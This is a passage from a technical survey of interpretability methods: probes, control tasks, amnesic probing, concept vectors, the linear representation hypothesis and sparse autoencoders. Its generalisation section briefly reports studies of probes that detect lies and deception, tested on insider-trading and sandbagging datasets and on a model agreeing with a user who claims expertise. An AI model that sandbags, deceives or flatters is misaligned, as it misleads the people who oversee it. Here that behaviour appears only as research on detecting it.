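| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

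The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 percentage points on the real task but learned the random labels almost as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. In predicting which word each word depends on, the same kind of probe did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%). Even the linear probe memorised many of the random labels. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units made the nonlinear probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, the usual way of restraining probes, did not reliably help.

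Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. The linear probe's accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

Their control detects memorisation of words, but other shortcuts need other controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes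 beat their controls, with an average AUROC difference of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### How hard the information is to extract

Selectivity depends on the size and settings of the probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that includes the effort of training. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any help. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. For n labels with K classes, the total length is

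L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and the sum runs over all later labels, each predicted by the most recently trained probe.

For example, with 1,000 labels in two classes, a first block of 100 takes 100 bits to encode. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take about 0.15 bits each, and the total is 237 bits. If a probe on other activations stays at chance for the next 400 labels and reaches 0.9 only for the last 500, the total is 100 + 400 + 76 = 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needed far more examples. Voita and Titov also describe a version that counts the size of the probe instead, and the two versions gave similar results.

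They repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison with a larger nonlinear probe. For ELMo's first layer, the code was 96 kilobits long for the real labels and 515 for the random ones, although the accuracies were 97.5% and 91.9%. For the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the code for the random labels was still longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. The random labels had the longer code in all ten probe settings tested, while accuracy on the embeddings was higher for the random labels in eight.

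Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raise a more basic objection. They define the goal of probing as measuring the mutual information between a property T and an activation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. For English parts of speech, the estimates were 3.61 bits for H(T) and 0.23 bits for H(T | R), using activations from a multilingual version of BERT.

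A model computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. If no two sentences produce identical activations, which is a mild assumption, they also contain no less, because the sentence could in principle be recovered from them. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much the sentence determines the property, which is a fact about the language, and would give the same result for every model that meets the assumption.

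Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, since a weaker one only underestimates the information in the activations. They also see nothing wrong with a probe memorising words, since people learn words partly that way. In their tests, simple word vectors that ignore context left 0.39 bits of uncertainty about English parts of speech, only 0.16 more than BERT's activations. In six of the eleven languages tested, these vectors did as well as BERT or slightly better.

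The usual reply is that ease of extraction matters more than the amount of information. An encrypted letter contains everything that the original does, but a reader without the key can't use it. A model's later layers can do only a limited amount of computation on an activation, so they could plausibly use a property that a simple probe can find. Pimentel and colleagues accept that measuring ease of extraction is a reasonable aim and call for a rigorous way to do it. They point out that counting a probe's layers doesn't work, because a single hidden layer with enough units can represent almost any function. Voita and Titov's code length is a better candidate, since it increases when extracting the property takes more data or a larger probe.

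Even easy extraction may show little about what a model has learned. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two known quantities into simulated networks. With about 100 units or more, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly even from a network with random weights. They then predicted the activations from the two quantities. In networks with 1,024 units, the quantities accounted for 99% of the variance of the activations after training with a penalty on large weights, but only about 20% with random weights. Six vision transformers fell between the two. A linear probe can therefore succeed on a property that accounts for little of the variance in the activations, and comparison with an untrained network is a useful check. Voita and Titov made that comparison with a different probe, which predicted parts of speech from ELMo's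 representations. Accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, but the code lengths differed much more, at 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the random one.

### Removing a property to see whether the model uses it

None of these measures shows whether the model uses the information. To test this, Elazar and colleagues removed a property from BERT's activations and checked how well BERT could still predict words. They call the method amnesic probing.

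Deleting one probe's direction is usually not enough. Removing the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) from the two "bank" activations leaves (2, −0.32, 0.24) and (2, −1.76, 1.32). Both now score zero on that direction, but a new probe could still separate them using (0, −0.8, 0.6). Removing that direction too leaves both activations at (2, 0, 0), so no probe can tell them apart. Elazar and colleagues repeated this cycle of training and deletion until a linear probe did barely better than always choosing the most common label.

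Deleting many directions damages a model regardless of what information they carry, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's word accuracy was 94% before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
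| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT evidently relies on parts of speech at this point. It does not seem to rely on the starts of phrases, although a probe identified them with accuracy far above the 59% expected from always guessing the most common label. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing the property, though six is a small sample.

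The result for grammatical links is less convincing than the drop to 7.1% suggests. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30, and deleting random directions was nearly as harmful. Removing a property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct labels again and retrained the word-prediction step. Accuracy returned to or near its original level for every property except grammatical links, where it reached only 73.8%.

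Accuracy started high because BERT was given each word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the words, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at about 57%, and removing information about where phrases start or end lowered it by roughly one percentage point. An earlier layer may also have used phrase boundaries before the information was removed. Harmless deletion is therefore only weak evidence that BERT doesn't use them, as it was for the transformers trained on brackets.

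### Whether probes carry over to new data

Held-out texts usually come from the same dataset as the training texts and share its peculiarities. A probe may have learned those peculiarities instead of the property, which researchers can check by testing it on a different dataset.

In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes that detect malicious prompts were almost perfect on their own datasets, but so was a simple classifier that counted short sequences of words and didn't use the model's activations. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for language proficiency on Qwen models lost 37.9% of their performance on new collections of learners' writing, apparently because they had relied on the language and topic of the texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes on Google's Gemini models struggled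 with long inputs and with conversations of several turns.

Researchers have tested truth more thoroughly than any other property. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of true and false statements, such as definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds. Each probe scored above 0.95 AUROC on the kind it was trained on and transferred well to the others. The probes scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They did no better on a dataset in which the model had been told to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on that dataset scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance, partly because its labels were reversed.

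A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a general truth direction must exist, even though training on one dataset had failed to find it. That failure therefore doesn't show that the model has several unrelated notions of truth. However, when Ying and colleagues steered the model along general directions, its answers became slightly worse, so the model may not use them. Cosine similarity between two probes' directions accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer scores. A version that gives less weight to directions along which the test activations barely vary accounted for 98%.

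In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found that deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B transferred much better to new datasets when restricted to a few well-chosen principal components of the training activations. To choose the components without labels from the new dataset, they had a language model compare the texts that scored highest and lowest on each one and judge whether the contrast suggested deception in general. This method closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best achievable one on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

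More capable models may also represent truth more consistently. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes trained on plain statements still work on negated ones. The probes worked on negated statements for none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

Better labels are another possible remedy. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to stop probes from using cues such as answer length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether that word was the right verdict. Right and wrong answers appear equally often with each word, so length alone does not predict the label.

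The researchers trained nonlinear probes on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, and tested them on two others. For Gemma 2 2B, a conventional probe's AUROC fell from 0.77 on TriviaQA to 0.65 and 0.54 on the other sets, while the new probe's fell from 0.76 to 0.74 and 0.65. Across three small models, the new probes did better in five of six transfers. However, the two kinds of probe read activations at different tokens, so the difference in labels may not account for all of the improvement.

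The new labels also don't fully prevent a probe from using answer length. Suppose 70% of short answers were right and 70% of long ones wrong. A probe that accepted "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones would then be correct 70% of the time. A nonlinear probe can learn this combination of length and answer word, but a linear one can't unless the model has already computed it. This may be one reason the nonlinear probes beat the linear ones in most of the tests.

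Good transfer can be misleading as well. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on lies about geography, that perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But there were only 12 facts per subject, and the lies all followed the same template, which the probe may have learned to recognise. A new dataset is a strict test only if it lacks the pattern the probe might be using.

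### What labels leave out

A probe can test only for the property in its labels. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, note that methods of this kind rely on a fixed set of concepts and may miss representations that nobody anticipated. A probe for money and water, applied to the activation of "bank" in GPT-2, could indicate one sense or the other but could not reveal the direction for words following "a" that Liu and Han found in the same activation. Someone reading the passages that most activate that direction could notice the pattern without having anticipated it.

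Exemplars can also expose a bad probe. If the passages that score highest for deception are all about finance, the probe may be detecting the topic instead, which its accuracy on the original dataset would not reveal. The structural probe is also limited by its labels, which come from linguists' trees. Its errors can show where a model's arrangement of words departs from those trees, but not what structure the model might have instead.

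## Concept vectors: turning examples into a direction

To get a concept vector, a person chooses a concept and supplies examples with and without it, and the method returns a direction inside the model. This is the reverse of using example images, where a researcher starts from a direction and shows a viewer what it responds to. Researchers use a concept vector to score new activations, or add it to activations to change what the model does. A probe also starts from labelled examples, but researchers mostly use it to test whether a property can be read from the activations.

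### Word offsets

The idea is older than transformers. Earlier embedding models gave each word a single vector, whatever its context, and researchers found that subtracting one word's vector from another's seemed to isolate the relation between them. *Predicting drug-gene relations via analogy tasks with word embeddings* (2024) sets out the best-known example. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", a program searches the vocabulary for the word w that maximises

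cos(king − man + woman, w)

and the search returns "queen".

However, the standard code excludes the three input words from the search results. Suppose man is (1, 1), woman is (2, 1), king is (1, 5) and queen is (4, 5). Then king − man + woman is (2, 5), which has a cosine of 0.98 with "king" and 0.96 with "queen". The nearest word is "king", and the program returns "queen" only because "king" is excluded.

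Real embeddings often behave like this. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019) reports that when the input words are allowed as answers, "man is to king as woman is to" is usually completed with "king", and accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 0.74 to 0.21. Excluding the input words also affects claims about bias. Researchers had cited "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" as evidence of prejudice in the embeddings, but the original code could not have returned "doctor" for the woman because "doctor" was an input word.

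The offset may contribute little even when the answer is correct. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) tested "man is to x as woman is to what?" on 550 word pairs unrelated to gender. The top answer for "apple" was "apples", and the search found the plural for 76% of the words in the plurals category. The two words in each pair were similar, with an average cosine of 0.62, so the search was probably returning a close neighbour of x. A better test is whether the offsets of many pairs, such as man–woman and king–queen, point in the same direction.

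### Testing with concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method for image classifiers. It measures how much a concept chosen by a person, such as stripes, influences the classifier's prediction of a class, such as "zebra".

1. Collect images that show the concept and a set of random images.
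2. Record the network's activations for both sets at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1.
4. For each image x of the class, calculate how the class score would change if the activation moved slightly along v.

The result of the last step is the sensitivity

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

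where f(x) is the image's activation and h is the class score computed from it. If the gradient ∇h were (1, 2, −1) and v were (0, 0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity would be 0.4, so a step of 0.1 along v would raise the score by about 0.04. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of images with S(x) > 0) / (number of images)

Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. Using this check, they rejected a vector for "dotted" that had scored highly for zebras in one layer.

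They also tested the method on networks for which they could estimate whether the caption or the picture mattered more. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network that relies on the caption should do badly without it, so accuracy on pictures without captions indicated which cue each network was using. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched these results. Fifty people who saw saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a decision, identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

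The TCAV score ignores the size of each effect. If four zebra images had sensitivities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and −3, the score would be 0.75, although the average effect of stripes would be strongly negative. A slightly different set of random images could also turn the three small values negative and reduce the score to 0. For this reason, *α-TCAV* (2026) treats the concept vector as a random quantity, and shows that counting only whether each sensitivity is positive can give the score a large variance. *CEBaB* (2022) adapted TCAV to text classifiers and used the sensitivities themselves instead of the count.

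### The difference between two averages

For language models, a simpler construction is common. A researcher collects texts with and without the concept, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

v = mean(activations with the concept) − mean(activations without it)

The invented activations used earlier for "bank" and similar words can supply a vector for water as opposed to money. The water examples are "bank" in "They fished from the bank", (2, 1, 2), and "shore" in "They fished from the shore", (1, 2, 2). The money examples are "bank" in "They borrowed from the bank", (2, −2, 1), and "loan" in "They repaid the loan", (2, −2, −1). The averages are (1.5, 1.5, 2) and (2, −2, 0), so

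v = (−0.5, 3.5, 2)

To use v as a detector, a researcher takes its dot product with an activation. The water examples score 6.5 and 10.5, and the money examples score −6 and −10. A new activation of (1, 1, 1) would score 5, which puts it on the water side.

To steer with v, the researcher replaces an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and lets the model continue. With α = 1, the activation for the borrowing "bank" becomes (1.5, 1.5, 3) and its score rises from −6 to 10.5. If v represents water, the model should write as if the bank were beside a river.

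### The linear representation hypothesis and the meaning of angles

These constructions rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three versions of it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In the subspace version, word pairs that differ only in the concept have parallel offsets. In the measurement version, a linear probe can detect the concept. In the intervention version, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

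Park and colleagues connect these versions by analysing the last step of a language model, where the probability of a next word is proportional to exp(λ · γ). Here λ is the model's vector for the context and γ is the word's row of the unembedding. They prove that if a concept's word pairs have parallel offsets in the unembedding, the shared direction works as a probe on λ. Steering requires a vector that raises the concept's probability without affecting concepts that can vary independently of it, which they call causally separable. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not, because a word can't make both.

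The probing and steering directions can differ, and training doesn't fix the angle between them. As in the recommendation models described earlier, stretching the γ vectors and shrinking the λ vectors to match leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, tripling the first number of every γ turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are no longer perpendicular.

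Park and colleagues propose choosing a notion of angle in which causally separable concepts are at right angles. They add the assumption that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one such concept reveals nothing about the other. That narrows the choice, and the simplest remaining option is the causal inner product:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Dividing by it undoes any stretching. If the word vectors had a variance of 1 in both directions before the first number was tripled, the variances afterwards would be 9 and 1. The causal inner product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) would then be 9/9 − 1 = 0, so the two concepts are at right angles again. The same matrix converts a probing direction u into a steering direction, Cov(γ)⁻¹u.

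Park and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts such as gender, plurals and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, a pair's offset matched the average offset of the other pairs much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Most causally separable concepts were nearly at right angles under the causal inner product. For the prompt "Long live the", adding the male-to-female steering vector changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen", and at the highest strength "king" was no longer among the top five. This is better evidence than the original analogy because it doesn't depend on excluding any word from the possible answers. However, they studied only the model's final step, not the intermediate layers where most researchers build concept vectors.

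Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that no version of the hypothesis depends on angles. Parallel offsets stay parallel however the space is stretched, and a probe can be adjusted to give the same readings. Angles appear only in the evidence for the hypothesis, such as a high cosine between two concept vectors. Yao and colleagues show that this matters in practice for the query and key vectors inside attention heads, which can be stretched in opposite ways without changing the model's output. A cosine between two keys therefore partly reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates. This stretching doesn't affect the residual stream, so it isn't a reason to doubt cosines measured there.

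### Evidence against the hypothesis

Near-right angles are weak evidence that the geometry reflects meaning. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically around ±0.016. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) examined later work that extends the causal inner product to categories such as animals. They found the same right angles and regular shapes with meaningless categories, and also with random, untrained unembeddings rescaled in the same way. These results don't rule out that the geometry reflects meaning.

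Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the causal inner product helps carry a concept vector from one language to another. They compared it with a control that had the same variances but random directions. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the causal inner product beat plain alignment in 50.3% of cases and the control did so in 51.0%, so the directions in Cov(γ) contributed nothing measurable to this task. Park and colleagues never claimed they would. Because neither version improved on plain alignment, the test provides little evidence about angles within one language.

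Other concepts can't be represented by a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle and the months in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as finding which day comes a given number of days after another. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday would point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.90). All seven steps would add up to zero, so averaging them would give no direction for "the next day". The circle still lies in a plane, so the finding contradicts the idea that each concept has one direction, but not the broader claim that concepts occupy linear subspaces.

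Natural text seems to use only seven points on the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) took web excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced the weekday with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together rather than moving one day towards the next.

A concept vector can also stop working in the middle of a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction that represents how factual a statement is. At first, a model may represent the denial that it has subjective experiences as more factual than the claim that it does. After a conversation about its consciousness, the order can reverse, even if that conversation is a replayed script that the model did not write. A vector built from short, isolated examples may therefore give the wrong reading later in a conversation.

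### AxBench: detection and steering compared

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared many ways of making concept vectors on the same tasks in *AxBench*. They used two layers in each of two Google Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from a list of descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which contained the concept.

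In the detection test, a method had to pick out new texts containing the concept. Some of the texts without it were deliberately made difficult by using a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model answered ten ordinary instructions while the researchers added the concept's vector. They used five instructions to choose how strongly to add the vector, then tested that strength on the other five. An AI judge gave each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0.

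| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| The same, with the latent chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
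| Word counts, without the model's activations | 0.914 | not applicable |

The difference in means detected concepts as well as any other method, but a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Most of these concepts can evidently be recognised from vocabulary alone, so a high detection score is weak evidence that a vector captures more than the concept's typical words.

The methods differed much more clearly in steering. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and its lead was larger on the 9-billion-parameter model, where it scored about 1.07. The difference in means scored about a quarter of the average for prompting. Prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. It doesn't explain any direction inside the model, but it is still the right comparison for anyone who wants to control a model.

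The linear probe was among the best detectors and nearly the worst method for steering. One possible reason is that a good detector also has to cancel out irrelevant variation. Suppose an activation's first number is water plus tone, and its second is tone. The probe (1, −1) measures water perfectly because the tone cancels. But increasing water raises only the first number, so the right vector for steering is (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) would also change the tone. Yao and colleagues note more generally that probe weights and differences between activations are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

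Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because many latents had poor descriptions. They matched latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, steering the 9-billion-parameter model with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. A random sample of latents with their old descriptions scored about as badly as before. The new result therefore applies to carefully selected latents, and the researchers also tuned the steering strength for each one. They noticed that the judge sometimes gave a concept score of 0 to texts that clearly contained the concept, so AxBench scores are somewhat unreliable for every method.

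### When steering works for the wrong reason

Steering is a stronger test than detection because it changes the model's computation. But a changed output doesn't prove that the vector represents the concept it is labeled with. A vector added near the last layer can change the output just by raising the scores of certain words. The vector that turned "king" into "queen" was built from the unembedding to do this, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the same direction to understand a sentence about a woman.

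Adding a large vector also disrupts the model, whatever the vector represents. In AxBench, models followed instructions less well as the steering strength increased, whichever method was used. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage". If a vector labelled "uncertainty" makes a model hesitant and repetitive, the cause might be this damage rather than the concept. A researcher can check this by adding a random vector of the same length, but equal length may not make the comparison fair. Acharya and colleagues found that steering Gemma and Llama models along directions in which the unembedding vectors vary a lot reduced fluency more than steering along directions in which they vary less.

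Another test is to remove the direction from the activations and see whether the behaviour disappears. Yao and colleagues discuss a study of refusal in which Arditi and colleagues ran both tests with the same difference-in-means vector. Adding the vector induced refusal, and removing its direction suppressed it. The effect of adding depends on the vector's length as well as its direction, while removal depends only on the direction, so the two results support slightly different claims.

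### Contrast sets in images and in text

The most basic problem is that the two sets of examples may differ in more than the concept. Suppose a fourth number in the "bank" activations recorded formality, and the water examples were all informal (0) while the money examples were all formal (4). The difference in means would be (−0.5, 3.5, 2, −4). This vector separates the original examples perfectly, but a formal sentence about fishing, (2, 1, 2, 4), would score −9.5, and an informal one about borrowing, (2, −2, 1, 0), would score −6. The borrowing sentence would wrongly score higher for the water sense than the fishing sentence.

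In vision, people can often spot this kind of mistake by looking at images. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs. When they sorted neckties by a vector for "model women", the top three pictures all showed women. They also synthesised images to activate concept vectors as strongly as possible, and those for knitted texture and two dog breeds were recognisable. People can still miss some problems this way. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that a vector can be entangled with related concepts or depend on where in the image the concept appears, and that vectors from different layers may not have the same effect.

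With text, a researcher would have to read all the examples and could still miss a difference between those that contain the concept and those that don't. In AxBench, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts that contain a concept, while the Gemma model under study wrote the ones that don't. A concept vector could therefore partly encode which model wrote the text. GPT-4o mini also wrote the difficult negative examples in the detection test, so a vector that detected only which model wrote the text would misclassify those but still classify the ordinary negative examples correctly.

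The best way to keep other differences out of the vector is to use pairs of texts that differ only in the concept. Park and colleagues give the example of "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Subtracting one sentence's representation from the other's cancels out their shared topic, length and style. In the weekday study, only the last word changed. This method works for concepts that a writer can switch by changing a word or two. An honest argument can't be made deceptive that way, and rewriting the whole passage brings back the differences in wording that the pairs were meant to remove.

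## Sparse autoencoders and the features they find

Probes and concept vectors start from a property a researcher has already named, so they miss directions nobody expected, such as GPT-2's direction for words following "a". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a language model's activations and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for, and they explain a single activation by listing the directions that make it up.

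### Rebuilding an activation from a few directions

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. In an SAE, the encoder converts the activation x into a list f with one number for each latent, and the decoder converts f back into an approximate copy x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Because of the ReLU, any latent with a negative score is inactive. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. Training adjusts both matrices and both constant vectors to minimise the average of

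loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

over millions of tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose an SAE has learned the four directions below, which a researcher later labeled, and receives the fishing "bank" activation x = (2, 1, 2). For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and b_dec is zero.

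| Latent | Direction | Dot product with x | Encoder constant | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| Noun | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| Place | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| Money | (0, −1, 0) | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0 |

The decoder adds up the three active latents:

x̂ = 2.0 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) + 1.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.8, 1.2, 2.0)

The squared error is 0.08 and the activations sum to 4.2, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.08 + 0.42 = 0.50. Without the "place" latent it would be 0.24 + 0.38 = 0.62, so training favours keeping that latent active. With λ = 0.5, the loss would be 2.18 with the latent and 2.14 without it, so training would favour switching it off. The number of properties in the explanation therefore depends partly on λ.

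Real dictionaries are much larger. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The dictionaries had between 768 and 98,304 latents, with about 35 to 44 active at a time. Having more latents than dimensions fits the superposition hypothesis.

The penalty also pulls every activation towards zero, even when the feature is clearly present, which makes the reconstruction worse. Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the k highest-scoring latents for each token. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

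### From small models to Claude and GPT-4

In 2023, Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al. trained SAEs on small language models and found latents with simple descriptions, such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". In 2024, researchers scaled the method up to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic researchers found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, and when they increased its activation, Claude brought the bridge into its answers.

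Results were less encouraging in 2025, when simple baselines beat SAEs at detecting concepts and at steering, as they had in AxBench. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that year that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Others continued working on SAEs, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent uses in debugging deployed models and in finding candidate biomarkers inside a model of epigenetics. Much of the research in 2026 is about whether the latents correspond to anything the language model itself represents.

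### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. Then they trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

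In the more realistic version of the test, some features were common and most were rare. All four SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a design called Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK recovered 3. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

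An SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features because many different combinations of 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions come close to any given activation. The TopK result shows that the choice of SAE matters a great deal, so the low figures don't apply to SAEs in general. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike those of real text.

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions that were partly random. One version kept random decoder directions fixed during training, and another kept a random encoder fixed. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The main tests used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents.

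| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a latent's description to predict which passages activate the latent, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the editing test, the researchers replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", aiming to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating its people as French speakers.

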